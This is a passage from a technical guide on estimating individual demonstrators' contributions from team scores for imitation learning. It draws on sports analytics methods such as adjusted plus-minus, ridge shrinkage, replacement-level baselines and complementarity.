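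Pulling a newcomer's rating towards zero is reasonable only if newcomers are, on average, as good as everyone else. If they tend to be worse, it is better to pull their ratings towards a lower value, perhaps one estimated from all rarely used demonstrators together. The analyst can choose a still better value for each newcomer by using evidence of what that person did in the recordings.

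## Adding evidence about each demonstrator's own behaviour

A newcomer with four episodes has only four team scores, but the recordings of those episodes may contain thousands of the newcomer's actions. An analyst who knows which actions usually go with good ratings can use the newcomer's actions to predict their contribution. Ridge regression can then pull the newcomer's noisy rating towards that prediction instead of towards zero.

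### Rosenbaum's hybrid rating

Rosenbaum found adjusted plus-minus too noisy to be very useful by itself, so he combined it with game statistics in three steps:

1. Compute each player's "pure" rating from line-ups and scores.
2. Run a second regression, with one row per player, that predicts the pure ratings from 14 individual statistics such as points, assists and steals. The prediction for each player is his statistical rating.
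3. Average the two ratings, giving more weight to the more precise one.

The second step works because it pools everyone's data. One player's pure rating may be wrong by five points, but the errors of 420 players largely cancel when the regression estimates what a steal is worth. For an average player, one more assist per 40 minutes was associated with 1.14 more points per 100 possessions, and one more defensive rebound with only 0.11. Players with more minutes per game also had better ratings than their other statistics implied. Rosenbaum attributes this to coaches noticing useful things that the statistics omit, such as good defence. A workplace manager's choice of whom to put on important jobs might be informative in the same way.

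The third step uses the formula

overall rating = a × pure rating + (1 − a) × statistical rating

Rosenbaum chose the a that minimised the standard error for each player, but kept it between 10% and 90%. If the errors of the two ratings are independent, the best choice is

a = s² / (p² + s²)

where p is the standard error of the pure rating and s that of the statistical rating. Suppose a player has a pure rating of +8 with a standard error of 5, and a statistical rating of +1 with a standard error of 2. Then a is 4/29, or 14%, and his overall rating is +2.0 with a standard error of 1.9.

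The value of s depends partly on a guess. Rosenbaum assumed that statistics miss 15% of players' true contributions, because otherwise s would fall almost to zero with enough games. A developer can improve on this guess by checking how much the ratings of demonstrators with long records differ from their predicted ratings.

Nine of the top twenty players by pure rating were surprising names, compared with only one of the top twenty by overall rating. That player, Brian Cardinal, had been a remarkably efficient scorer. The overall ratings therefore agree better with players' reputations, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate.

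*Introducing BPM 2.0* (Lynch, 2020) describes Box Plus-Minus, a later rating of the same kind that uses a player's individual statistics and his team's overall performance. Developers who copy the method with few demonstrators should choose two or three behaviours in advance. With 20 demonstrators and 14 statistics, for example, the second regression would mostly fit luck. They should also leave each person out of the regression that predicts that person's rating.

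### Shrinking towards a prediction

Analysts now usually combine the two kinds of evidence in a single ridge regression. The penalty becomes

λ × sum of (rating − predicted rating)²

An analyst can fit this with ordinary ridge software. They subtract the predicted contributions of a team's members from its score, run the regression on the remainder, and add each person's prediction back to their coefficient. For someone whose teammates are already well known, the result is

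rating = n/(n + λ) × mean residual + λ/(n + λ) × predicted rating

The penalty λ should now be the variance of luck divided by the variance of contributions around their predictions. In the earlier example of a newcomer and a veteran, λ was 16. If behaviour explains half the variance in contributions, λ doubles to 32.

| Predicted rating | Newcomer, 4 episodes averaging +10 | Veteran, 64 episodes averaging +4 |
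| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −1.6 | +1.7 |
| 0 | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| +3 | +3.8 | +3.7 |

The newcomer's rating depends mostly on the prediction and the veteran's mostly on team scores.

Predictions also help separate partners who always work together. If Ana and Carl cooked only with each other, plain ridge regression would split their combined four soups equally. If their recorded behaviour predicts +3 for Ana and −2 for Carl, the combined regression keeps the total of four but takes the gap of five from the predictions, so it rates Ana at +4.5 and Carl at −0.5. Carl now ranks below Ben, as he should. However, because the gap comes entirely from the predictions, it is only as accurate as the behavioural evidence.

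Football suits this approach because goals and substitutions are rare. In *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings*, Matano, Richardson and colleagues (2018) based their predictions on the video game FIFA, whose makers rate more than 18,000 footballers using the opinions of over 9,000 coaches, scouts and season-ticket holders. They set each player's predicted contribution to the difference between his FIFA rating and the average, multiplied by a constant estimated from match data. They used ratings published before each season, so the season's results could not have influenced the ratings.

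They tested the model on three English Premier League seasons by predicting the goal difference in matches left out of the fitting. The combined model had the smallest error in all three. FIFA ratings alone beat a model that used only home advantage, but ordinary ridge ratings beat FIFA ratings alone in two of the three seasons.

A second test used all matches up to a given month to predict the next two months. FIFA ratings alone predicted best early in the season, but both other models were better by February. The combined model's weaker early predictions are a little surprising, because with no matches played it should rely entirely on FIFA ratings. Matano and colleagues chose the spread of player ability by intuition, and a smaller value would have kept early ratings closer to the FIFA-based predictions.

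Some individual ratings changed a lot. Zlatan Ibrahimović, whom FIFA rated very highly, rose from slightly below average in the ordinary ridge ratings to 19th in the combined ones. Mohamed Salah, the league's player of the year, fell from first to fourth.

The prediction can come from different kinds of sources. *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (2026) rates whole basketball line-ups and builds its starting values from the members' individual ratings in the previous season. *Rating Players of Counter-Strike* (2024) uses an existing index of individual statistics for a combat video game, though it notes that the index may not be the best choice. Jacobs proposes predictions from box scores (the standard tables of individual statistics) for players with few possessions, but warns that the box scores of his period are unreliable.

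### When every identity appears only once

Evidence about behaviour is essential in anonymous data, where each person gets a new identifier in every episode, because team scores alone cannot distinguish one teammate's quality from another's. More episodes don't help, since they only add identifiers that each appear once.

The analyst can get around this by treating people who behave alike as one demonstrator. Suppose some anonymous cooks spend a lot of time in front of the counter. If pairs with no such cook average 14 soups, pairs with one average 11 and pairs with two average 8, each of these cooks lowers the total by about three soups compared with the other cooks. All members of a group get the same rating, so the analyst still can't tell a good member from a bad one.

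Grouping by behaviour requires a description of each person that a computer can compare. For the Overcooked experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues recorded how often each player chose each action in each of the game's 200 most common situations. They compressed these frequencies to three numbers per player and used a standard clustering algorithm to form three groups.

Demonstrators can behave differently and still be equally useful, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also use the team scores to choose the groups. Their method, EV-Clustering, gives each group one Exchange Value and looks for the grouping that maximises the variance of these values across demonstrators. A random grouping would mix good and bad demonstrators in every group, so each group would have a value close to the average.

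The justification relies on the additive model. If contributions add up, a group's value depends only on the average contribution of its members. The total variance of individual contributions is fixed and splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

Making the first part as large as possible therefore makes the second as small as possible, which puts people with similar contributions together.

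Without additivity, the argument can fail completely. Suppose half the cooks only chop and half only serve. A chopper and a server together deliver 16 soups, while two cooks with the same role deliver 4. Choppers and servers are equally valuable on average, so grouping cooks by role gives a variance of zero. EV-Clustering would rank almost any other grouping higher, even though this one explains every score.

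Luck can also raise the variance, because the proof concerns true team values and an analyst has only noisy scores. Suppose 200 equally good people each appear once, in 100 pairs, and luck typically moves a score by three soups. If the analyst puts everyone from the higher-scoring half of the episodes in one group, its members look 2.4 soups better per person than the rest. That grouping has a large variance, but it repeats the mistake of selecting high-scoring episodes. A random grouping made without looking at the scores would typically produce a gap of only about 0.4. If the analyst tried 500 unrelated groupings and kept the best, luck alone would produce a gap of about 1.4.

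Franzmeyer and colleagues limit this problem for anonymous data by starting from the behaviour groups and penalising departures from them. They then run the search 500 times from slightly different starting points and keep the result with the highest variance. In a test on simulated cooks, grouping by scores alone worked well when the data included half of the possible teams, and worst when each cook appeared once. Grouping by behaviour alone worked very well. But a single setting in the simulation controlled how helpfully each cook behaved, so behaviour was an unusually good guide. Nobody could repeat the test on the human recordings, because the players' true contributions are unknown.

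A developer can check whether a grouping is due to luck by choosing it on half the episodes, assigning the new people in the other half to groups by behaviour, and estimating the groups' values on that half. The developer can also shuffle the scores among the episodes and repeat the whole search many times. If the shuffled scores often give as much variance as the real ones, the groups probably don't mean much.

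### Methods from robot learning

Robot engineers have a similar problem with demonstrators who work alone, since people differ in how skilfully they operate a robot. *TUCO* (2026) divides the methods for choosing among their recordings into those that judge a recording by its own properties and those that judge how useful it is for training the system. The methods below don't need an individual score for each demonstrator, but they all need some other information about what counts as good.

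Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, prefer recordings in which actions are varied overall but predictable from the situation. They measure this by mutual information:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the unpredictability of actions overall, and H(A | S) is the unpredictability that remains once the situation is known. The method uses no outcomes, but it assumes that every demonstration succeeded, which is dangerous for team data. If Carl reliably steps in front of whichever counter his partner is approaching, his actions are varied overall but predictable from the situation, so he might score well despite blocking his partner.

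In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate each demonstrator's expertise without using outcomes. They assume everyone mixes actions from one good and one bad way of working, in different proportions. A classifier learns who tends to produce which actions, and the method alternates between scoring the actions and estimating the proportions. The recordings alone don't show which way of working is the good one, so an expert has to check a few actions, though one check worked about as well as five.

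With six simulated demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the average error was under half a percentage point. When the shares ranged only from 5% to 15%, the estimates were too high by about 3 to 13 points, though still in the right order on average. Pan and colleagues simulated the demonstrators using the same mixing that the method assumes, so real people would probably be harder to rate. The method also restarts whenever its estimates are too similar, so if the demonstrators were equally good, it might keep restarting until it found a difference that didn't exist.

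Two other methods use influence functions, which estimate how a trained system would change if a recording had more weight in training. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) measures influence on a separate validation set, so the developer needs examples worth matching. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measures influence on the trained robot's own successes and failures, using 100 trial runs per task in simulation and 25 on real robots. A developer with team recordings could try the same approach with the scores of a team of copies of the trained system, which would at least measure what the developer wants to improve.

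Training on selected recordings may not work much better than training on all of them. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of the method from Agia and colleagues, along with scores for length, smoothness and variety, on successful recordings by operators of different skill. No selection was significantly better than training on all the data, although the results don't rule out useful gains. One score meant to measure smoothness ranked recordings almost exactly by length. On one task, training on the shortest half gave 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all the data. Selection may matter more in a pool like the simulated kitchens, where some people's recordings do real harm to training.

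### Rewarding the appearance of good work

A rating that uses behaviour partly rewards people for resembling good demonstrators. Predictions based on behaviour will be too low for someone who helps in ways nobody records, and too high for someone with impressive but useless habits. Nylon Calculus' *Freelance Friday* (2016) found both errors in ESPN's Real Plus-Minus, which pulls basketball ratings towards predictions from individual statistics. The predictions made Cory Joseph look like a bad defender, while large numbers of blocks and rebounds helped Hassan Whiteside look like a good one.

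Robot data offer a clearer test, because researchers can insert mistakes on purpose. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, simulated an arm carrying an object to a goal and, in 40% of the demonstrations, made it drop the object too early. The faulty demonstrations usually scored higher for smooth movement than the good ones. A robot trained on the smoothest demonstrations succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 36% when trained on the whole mixture and 63% when trained only on good demonstrations. The gap between 27% and 36% could be luck, since Bedi repeated the training only three times. Selecting demonstrations with the best score, which was also based on where the arm and object went, raised success to 48%. For cooks, this suggests recording what happens to the soup as well as how people move.

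Agia and colleagues tested a mixture much like Rosenbaum's, which gave equal weight to influence on success and a score for consistent behaviour. It worked better than influence alone when the main problem was clumsy demonstrations, but worse on a task where the robot had to put a recycling bin under a shelf. Most demonstrators slid the bin, and the rest lifted it. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The consistency score had favoured sliding because it looked tidier, and robots trained on the demonstrations the mixture selected kept trying to slide the bin. Influence alone favoured lifting, and robots trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

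The problem can get worse once demonstrators know which actions raise their ratings. If putting onions in pots raises a cook's rating, a cook who wants a bonus can fill pots that nobody needs. The number of onions then no longer predicts the number of soups as it did before, and a system that imitates this cook will learn the same habit. Refitting the predictions on recent team scores can reveal the change if there are enough new episodes.

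A developer should therefore keep the rating from team scores alone alongside the combined one. If the two differ for a demonstrator with a long record, the developer should trust the rating from team scores more. If they differ for a newcomer, someone should watch the newcomer's recordings before deciding whether to use them.

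## Choosing the baseline: average or replacement

A rating measured from the pool's average is enough to rank demonstrators per episode. A developer may also want to know how much someone has contributed in total, for example when deciding whose contract to renew. The total depends on the baseline, which is the performance that counts as zero:

value above baseline = (rating − baseline rating) × exposure

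The usual choices are the average member of the pool and replacement level, the performance obtainable from someone readily available at minimal cost.

### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

Moving the baseline changes every demonstrator's per-episode rating by the same amount, so the ranking by that rating stays the same. Totals change in proportion to the number of episodes each demonstrator played. If the baseline falls by one soup per episode, the total for a demonstrator with 200 episodes rises by 200 soups, while the total for one with 20 episodes rises by 20.

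FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?* gives an example from the 2012 baseball season. In 600 plate appearances (turns at bat), Zack Cozart, a regular player, produced 8.1 fewer runs than an average hitter would have. Danny Worth, a reserve, fell 2.9 runs short in 90. Worth has the better total, although Cozart hit better per plate appearance. At his own rate, Worth would have fallen 19.3 runs short over 600 plate appearances.

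The next table recalculates both totals with lower baselines.

| Baseline, in runs per 600 plate appearances | Cozart's total | Worth's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | −8.1 | −2.9 |
| 6.1 below average | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 20 below average | +11.9 | +0.1 |

The totals are equal when the baseline is the difference in runs divided by the difference in plate appearances, which is −5.2/510 runs per appearance, or 6.1 runs below average per 600. With any lower baseline, Cozart has the higher total. Twenty runs per 600 appearances is a realistic gap between average and replacement hitters. In a 2012 table, Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* puts this gap at 245 runs over Torii Hunter's 7,303 plate appearances, or about 20 per 600.

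A lower baseline does not remove the problem. *Tripod* (2020), an essay on baselines, points out that the same reversal happens around any zero point. It rates each player by the share of games a team would win if it hit as well as the player and had an average defence. With a baseline of .350, a player at .355 with 10 plate appearances gets a higher total than one at .345 with 500. Replacement level moves these reversals to the bottom of the ranking, where they affect fewer decisions.

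The meaning of a negative total also depends on the baseline. Someone truly below replacement level is, by definition, worse than a cheap alternative, but someone who is only below average may still be much better than anyone the team could get to replace them.

### How baseball fixed its replacement level

The baseball analyst Tom Tango defined replacement level as the talent a club could get for the minimum salary, or by giving up very little in a trade. Turning this into a number takes some judgment. Baseball-Reference and FanGraphs, the two main sites that publish wins above replacement (WAR), used different numbers until March 2013, when they agreed that a team of replacement players would win 29.4% of its games, or about 48 of 162 in a full season.

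An average team wins half its games. With 30 teams playing 162 games each, the wins above replacement available in a season are

30 × 162 × (0.500 − 0.294) ≈ 1,000

Baseball-Reference's *Adjustment to WAR Replacement Level* (2013) reports that the site had previously set replacement level at .320, which gave 875 wins, and that FanGraphs had set it at .260, which gave 1,166. FanGraphs' own announcement, *Unifying Replacement Level*, gives its old level as .265.

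The change had large effects on long careers. Luis Aparicio lost 14.2 of his 63.5 wins on FanGraphs. The pitcher Jack Morris had 56.9 wins on FanGraphs and 39.3 on Baseball-Reference, and FanGraphs attributed the gap to the baseline. The baseline seems to explain only about half of it, because Baseball-Reference reports that a gap of 9 wins remained after both sites adopted the same level.

FanGraphs offers two checks on the new level. It had looked at 24 players whom clubs had recently signed to minor-league contracts or claimed when other clubs no longer wanted them. Over two seasons, their combined value was almost exactly zero by the old FanGraphs standard, so it would be a little below zero by the new one, which is slightly higher. FanGraphs also found that 627 of the 628 players with at least 6,000 career plate appearances were above the new level. The second check can only show that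 a level is too high, because an even lower level would pass too.

The figure is therefore partly a convention. In *openWAR*, Baumer, Jensen and Matthews (2013) call it ad hoc and suspect that much of its appeal was that it was a round number. They propose a rule based on the size of the league, which has room for 750 players on 30 teams of 25. The 390 position players and 360 pitchers with the most playing time count as major-league players, and everyone else counts as a replacement. Under this rule, 534 of the 1,284 players in the 2012 season were replacements.

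That rule is easier to justify, but it also requires choosing whom to count. *Tripod* divided American League hitters from 1990 to 1993 into starters, regular backups and the rest. Backups produced runs at 87% of the league's average rate, and the remaining players at 74%. An analyst who defines a replacement as anyone who isn't a starter will get a level between 74% and 87%.

In some settings, replacement level has no clear meaning. Sports Reference publishes a plus-minus rating for college basketball but not a value over replacement. *Adding Box Plus/Minus (BPM) to College Basketball* (2015) explains that the idea depends on a market with salaried players and teams on an equal footing, which college basketball lacks. Replacement level may be similarly hard to define for a collection of recordings by volunteers.

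### What carries over to team scores

Baseball analysts build WAR from individual events. For each turn at bat, *openWAR* measures how much the team's expected runs changed, then divides that change among the players involved. If fielders usually turn 80% of balls hit to a certain spot into outs, they get 80% of the credit or blame for such a ball and the pitcher gets 20%.

This accounting needs more than team scores, but the baseline doesn't, and basketball analysts already use one with ratings of the plus-minus type. Sports Reference (2014) sets replacement level at −2.0 points per 100 possessions and calculates

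value over replacement = [rating − (−2.0)] × share of the team's minutes played

If replacement level is −2, a player rated +1 who plays 80% of the minutes gets (1 + 2) × 0.8 = 2.4. An average player with the same minutes gets 1.6, and a player rated −2 gets zero however much he plays.

For demonstrators, the rating would come from the regression and the exposure from the number of episodes. That leaves the replacement level, which is often estimated from people who appear too rarely to rate individually.

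### Estimating the level from little-used members

Hockey analysts often use the term "poor man's replacement" for a method that treats all players below some amount of playing time as one group and uses the group's average performance as the baseline. Evolving-Hockey's *Wins Above Replacement* (2019) first tried using players on the minimum salary, but too few of them had played enough, so it switched to playing time. On the power play, 816 little-used forwards were together below average by 251.7 goals in 39,064 minutes, or 0.39 goals per hour. Taylor Hall was 6.4 goals above average in 220 minutes, so he was 6.4 + 220 × 0.39/60 = 7.8 goals above replacement.

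With ridge regression, the analyst should combine the replacement group into one column before fitting the model. Suppose 40 newcomers have four episodes each and contribute three fewer soups per episode than average. With the penalty of 16 from the earlier example, and teammates whose ratings are already well estimated, ridge regression keeps only 4/20 of each newcomer's shortfall. Their individual ratings then average −0.6, which makes replacements look nearly as good as everyone else. If they share one column, it covers 160 episodes and its coefficient is 160/176 × −3, or −2.7.

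In *NHL WAR (Wins Above Replacement) Explained*, Bacon used ridge regression for part of a hockey rating and set replacement level by rank in ice time. About 37% of skaters with at least 200 minutes over three seasons rated below replacement. If better players were available for almost nothing, clubs would be making many mistakes. Luck would push some decent players below replacement level, but Bacon also notes that ridge regression pulls players with little ice time more strongly towards average. That would set replacement level too high, which may help explain why so many skaters fell below it.

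*nflWAR*, a rating system for American football, avoids this by giving all replacement players at a position the same name in the data before fitting its model. *nflWAR* (2018) also shows how much the ratings depend on who counts as a replacement. Of 71 quarterbacks in the 2017 season, 25 were replacements when the group was defined as those who took part in under 10% of their team's quarterback plays, and 39 were when it was defined as those who hadn't thrown a pass in the first quarter of their team's opening game. The second group probably included some backups who were better than the starters, and using it as the baseline gave the other quarterbacks lower values.

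Some little-used demonstrators may be weak, while others may be new, expensive or called in only for difficult jobs. Pooling them all gives a replacement level that describes none of them well, so it helps to find out why each person appears so rarely.

#### Counting the people left out

When an analyst deletes the columns for little-used players, a line-up that includes one of them appears to have only four players. Watts and colleagues tested Dummy RAPM, their fix for this problem, on 19,589 games from 16 NBA seasons between 2006–07 and 2024–25.

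They deleted the columns of players who averaged under ten minutes per game played. Because the average counts only games a player appeared in, a star injured for most of the season keeps his own column. They then added ten columns, five for each side, to record whether a line-up contained exactly one, two, three, four or five deleted players.

They chose the ten-minute limit and the penalties by fitting models to games from October to December of each season and comparing predictions for January and February. They then refitted the models to all games through February and used the line-ups that actually played to predict the final margins in March and April.

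| Treatment of little-used players | Average error in points |
| --- | --- |
| Delete their columns | 12.897 |
| Keep a column for every player | 12.882 |
| Delete their columns but count them | 12.856 |

Deletion with counting beat deletion alone in 13 of the 16 seasons, by an average of 0.042 points (95% interval 0.013 to 0.070), so the improvement is tiny but probably real. Compared with keeping every player, deletion alone was 0.015 points worse and deletion with counting was 0.026 points better, but luck could explain either difference. Watts and colleagues therefore make a good case for counting people whose columns an analyst has deleted, but only a weak case for deleting the columns.

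The new coefficients aren't a good estimate of replacement level. Having two little-used players on the home side was associated with a margin only 0.59 points worse per 100 possessions, compared with 1.59 points for one. If contributions add up, two should lower the margin about twice as much as one. Line-ups with two such players were about one-eighth as common as those with one, so the penalty probably pulled the coefficient for two closer to zero. Coaches also tend to use these players in unusual circumstances, such as when others are injured.

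For small collections, a single column counting the little-used members in each team would give more stable estimates than a separate column for each possible count. The count's coefficient would estimate how much one such member adds relative to the zero point of the other ratings, and it could serve as the baseline.

### What would fill the gap

A developer should choose a replacement by asking what would happen without the demonstrator. If a company would hire someone new, the baseline is the expected performance of a recent recruit. If the company would use a cheap standard AI model instead, the developer can put that model in some teams and estimate its rating directly.

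If a developer deletes someone's recordings from a training set and the training program then draws the same number of examples from the other recordings, those recordings are the replacement, so the right baseline is their average, weighted by how often the program uses each one. Keeping a demonstrator who is better than a new recruit but worse than this average would lower the average quality of the examples. If no other recordings would fill the gap, deletion leaves a smaller training set. The developer can't tell from ratings whether that would be better, and has to train the system with and without the recordings and compare the results.

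Losing one person can also cause several changes, which *Tripod* calls "chaining". When a baseball team loses its first baseman, a decent reserve usually takes over, and a minor-league player takes the reserve's place.

Suppose a kitchen's main cook works 50 shifts at +4 soups per shift, a reserve works 10 at +1, and a new recruit would contribute −3. If the recruit took over the main cook's shifts, the kitchen would lose 50 × 7 = 350 soups. If the reserve took those shifts and the recruit took the reserve's ten, the total would fall from 210 to 20, a loss of 190. That is 3.8 soups for each of the main cook's shifts, so the main cook's effective baseline is +0.2 rather than −3. This assumes that the reserve has time for 50 shifts and performs as well when working more.

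The right baseline also depends on how much time there is to find a replacement. A manager who needs someone tonight may have to accept whoever is free, but in six months could train or recruit a better cook. Some baseball analysts therefore raise the baseline the longer a player's career lasts. *Tripod* describes one such scheme, based on how quickly new teams improved. Its baseline starts at .350 and rises to about .365 in the second year. For demonstrators, the baseline should match the period the decision covers, such as tonight's shift or a year's contract.

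### When average is the better baseline

A replacement-level baseline can make a below-average team look good. *Tripod* describes a full-time player worth two wins above replacement, whom any club would be glad to have. A team made up entirely of such players would win about 47.5% of its games, even though every player on it would have a positive value.

An average baseline is more useful when the developer wants to know whether a demonstrator is better than the pool's current standard. This matters for imitation because the trained system may fill every position. An average baseline also suits someone who has had few opportunities. FanGraphs prefers replacement level for measuring past value, but it makes an exception for a part-time player who may deserve a larger role, since his rate of performance matters more than his total.

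Reinforcement learning uses average baselines for a similar reason. In GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. Comparing attempts at the same task also removes the effect of the task's difficulty.

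An average baseline still gives a positive signal to the best of a bad group. Suppose a negative score means failure and four attempts score −0.9, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.2. The average is −0.7, so the last attempt counts as good although it failed. *CoRPO* (2025) warns that this is common early in training and on difficult tasks, when most attempts fail.

The Exchange Value has the same weakness. Because the values add up to zero, a pool of reckless drivers will include some with positive values unless all are equally reckless. Franzmeyer and colleagues let the developer adjust the threshold for imitation, but raising it still doesn't guarantee safe driving, because the scale is relative.

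### Setting an absolute safety bar

For safety, the developer needs a limit on the outcome itself, such as the number of incidents per hour. Team scores from a single team size can't give an individual's absolute contribution, but if contributions add up, they can be used to predict the score of a team of copies:

predicted score = average team score + team size × rating above average

When ratings average zero, the constant in the regression is the average team score. Suppose recordings with four cars average 2.0 incidents per hour, and replacing an average driver with the best one lowers that by 0.3. Four copies of the best driver would have about 2.0 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8 incidents per hour. If the limit is 0.5, even the best driver in the collection fails, and the developer needs better demonstrators.

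The prediction is also less certain than the rating. If the rating has a standard error of 0.1, the prediction for four copies has a standard error of about 0.4, before allowing for uncertainty in the average or for copies that interact badly. A driver with a predicted rate of 0.4 could easily be over the limit. The calculation can rule out clearly unsuitable demonstrators, but it can't show that a system trained on the others is safe.

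### When the pool changes

An average baseline moves whenever people join or leave. Suppose five cooks would contribute 6, 4, 2, 0 and −2 soups on some fixed scale. Their average is 2, so the cook who contributes 4 is rated +2. If newcomers who contribute 8 and 10 replace the two weakest cooks, the average rises to 6 and her rating falls to −2, although her cooking hasn't changed. A developer who imitates only people above average would now drop her.

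The analyst could not find the reason from average team scores alone. Those scores would rise by eight soups per pair, but an easier menu could have the same effect. The analyst can use the three cooks who stayed to put both years on one scale. Their ratings averaged +2 in the first year and −2 in the second, so the analyst adds four to every second-year rating. The cook's rating returns to +2, and the newcomers' ratings become +6 and +8.

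This works only if the cooks who stayed are as good as before. If each had improved by one soup, the newcomers' ratings would be one soup too low. A fixed version of an AI agent doesn't improve, so it is a better link if it takes part in enough teams in both years. Its partners may still learn to work with it.

Replacement level also changes. If a cheap standard model gets better, every human demonstrator's value above replacement falls, even if their performance hasn't changed. The lower value is correct for a hiring decision because the alternative has improved, but it doesn't mean the demonstrators have got worse. To tell whether the demonstrators or the replacement changed, a developer should keep one rating measured against a fixed reference and another, marked with its date, measured against whatever could replace the demonstrator at that time.

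## When contributions do not add up

A member's effect on the team score can depend on who the teammates are, which is called complementarity. For example, a cook who helps one partner may get in another's way. The additive model rules this out by assuming that each member adds the same amount to every team.

Suppose Eli, Fay and Gus take turns cooking with Hal and with Ivy. Hal likes to chop, while Ivy and Eli prefer to serve. The table shows how many soups each pair delivers, with no luck involved.

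| Cook | With Hal | With Ivy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eli | 18 | 6 |
| Fay | 14 | 12 |
| Gus | 12 | 10 |

Eli is the best of the three cooks when he works with Hal and the worst when he works with Ivy. The additive regression still gives him a single rating, which depends on how often he worked with each partner. In the next table, every cook works ten sessions, and a rating of zero is the average of the three cooks.

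| Sessions with Hal and with Ivy | Eli | Fay | Gus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 and 8 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Eli drops from first to last although he cooks the same way throughout. Each rating is a correct average over the partners he happened to have. The Exchange Value has a similar limitation, because an average over all possible teams can hide one very good partnership and one very bad one.

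The average can also lead to a poor assignment. With five sessions for each pair, the additive model predicts 15.7 soups for Fay and Hal and 14.7 for Eli and Hal. A manager using these predictions to choose Hal's partner would pick Fay, but Fay and Hal actually make four fewer soups a session than Eli and Hal.

An analyst can look for complementarity by averaging the regression's errors for each pair. In this example, Eli and Hal beat their prediction by 3.3 soups, and Eli and Ivy fall 3.3 short. Luck makes such errors hard to interpret in real data. Testing whether the gap between Eli and Fay changes with the partner requires comparing two gaps. The standard error of that comparison is twice that of the average gap, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many sessions.

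*From streaks to synergies* (Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looked for pairs of players whose contributions do not add up in six NBA seasons. It compared each pair's raw plus-minus when they played together to each player's raw plus-minus without the other. Herbert Jones and Jonas Valančiūnas of the 2022–23 New Orleans Pelicans both had negative figures apart and a clearly positive one together. Jarred Vanderbilt and Malik Beasley of the Utah Jazz showed the reverse. Some of this is probably luck, since these are extreme cases picked from a large number of pairs. Raw plus-minus also ignores the other three teammates and the opponents.

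Coaches seem to avoid some combinations of players. Immanuel Quickley and Jalen Brunson had similar roles for the New York Knicks in 2023–24, and both played a lot, but almost never at the same time. If coaches keep apart players who don't suit each other, a player's rating mostly reflects time played with teammates who suit him, so it will overstate his contribution to a team put together at random.

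### When a player gets new teammates

*Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting* (Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders, 2020) tests whether a basketball player's rating depends on how good his teammates are. If adjusted plus-minus removes teammates' influence, a player's rating should stay the same when his teammates improve.

One study used ESPN's Real Plus-Minus for 2,852 player-seasons from 2013–14 to 2018–19. For each player-season, it calculated the average rating of the player's teammates, weighted by minutes played. It then compared each player's ratings across seasons, adjusting for his age and the season. A player's rating rose by 0.17 points (standard error 0.04) for each one-point rise in his teammates' average rating.

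A good player may also raise his teammates' ratings, which would distort this comparison. A second regression therefore used instrumental variables. It predicted teammates' current ratings from their ratings in the previous season, which the current season's play could not have affected, and used only the predicted part. The estimate rose to 0.66. By position, it ranged from 0.55 for centres to 1.19 for point guards, though the figures for centres and shooting guards were only weakly significant.

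The 0.17 seems more believable. The second regression has no separate term for each player, so it partly compares good players with bad ones. Coaches tend to play starters with other starters, who were probably good last season too. Good players would then have highly rated teammates even if nobody helped anybody.

Even the 0.17 may not be due to complementarity. Ridge regression gives some of a strong player's credit to his usual teammates, as happened with demonstrators A and B. ESPN's measure also uses individual statistics such as assists, which increase when a player's teammates shoot well. A lucky season may also raise the ratings of all of a team's players together. The study gives good evidence that published ratings move with teammates' quality, but much weaker evidence about why.

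Ghimire and colleagues conclude that the ratings do not isolate a player's own contribution and are "not suited for out-of-sample prediction", which would make them a poor guide to how he would do in a new team. If a player moved to a team where his teammates were three points better on average, which is a big change, his rating would rise by about half a point under the first estimate and by two points under the second. Ratings in the data have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the correction would be modest under the first estimate but large under the second.

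Sill's ratings predicted unseen games well, but those games came late in the same season, when most players still had the same teammates. A rating that includes some of the teammates' credit can predict well as long as the teammates stay, so the test does not show whether the ratings separate a player's contribution from the teammates'.

Basketball-Reference raises a similar objection to tests that predict a whole league's results from past seasons. Teams rarely lose all their stars at once, and coaches usually give a new player the role he had before. Measuring how the errors grow as teams change is more informative. The basketball blog A Screaming Comes Across the Court (2013) compared the errors of several ratings for teams with no new players, teams that gave half their minutes to new players, and completely new teams. Nylon Calculus' *What's the best advanced stat?* (2019) measured changes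 in line-ups instead of whole rosters, because the Golden State Warriors had kept their three main players while replacing many of the others.

*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* recommends an even more direct test, which is to fit the ratings using only data from before a player's move and then compare the prediction with his performance afterwards. Shrinkage can't replace this test because it doesn't show whether a player's contribution will continue alongside different teammates.

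### Adding terms for combinations

The obvious remedy is to give combinations their own terms in the regression. With a term for each pair, the model becomes

expected score = constant + sum of members' contributions + sum of pair effects

Giving each pair of demonstrators its own term adds 190 unknowns for a pool of 20 and 19,900 for a pool of 200. Franzmeyer and colleagues had scores for only 100 StarCraft teams. If everyone works in pairs, these terms merely reproduce each pair's average score and give no information about pairs that have never worked together.

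Adding pair terms also changes what a member's own coefficient means, because part of the credit now goes to the pairs. In Josephs and Upton's invented ten-minute game, ordinary ridge regression ranks player C above player B, but adding pair terms reverses that order on the same scores. To compare two people in such a model, the analyst has to add to each person's coefficient the average pair effect that person would have with the intended teammates.

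#### One term for each line-up

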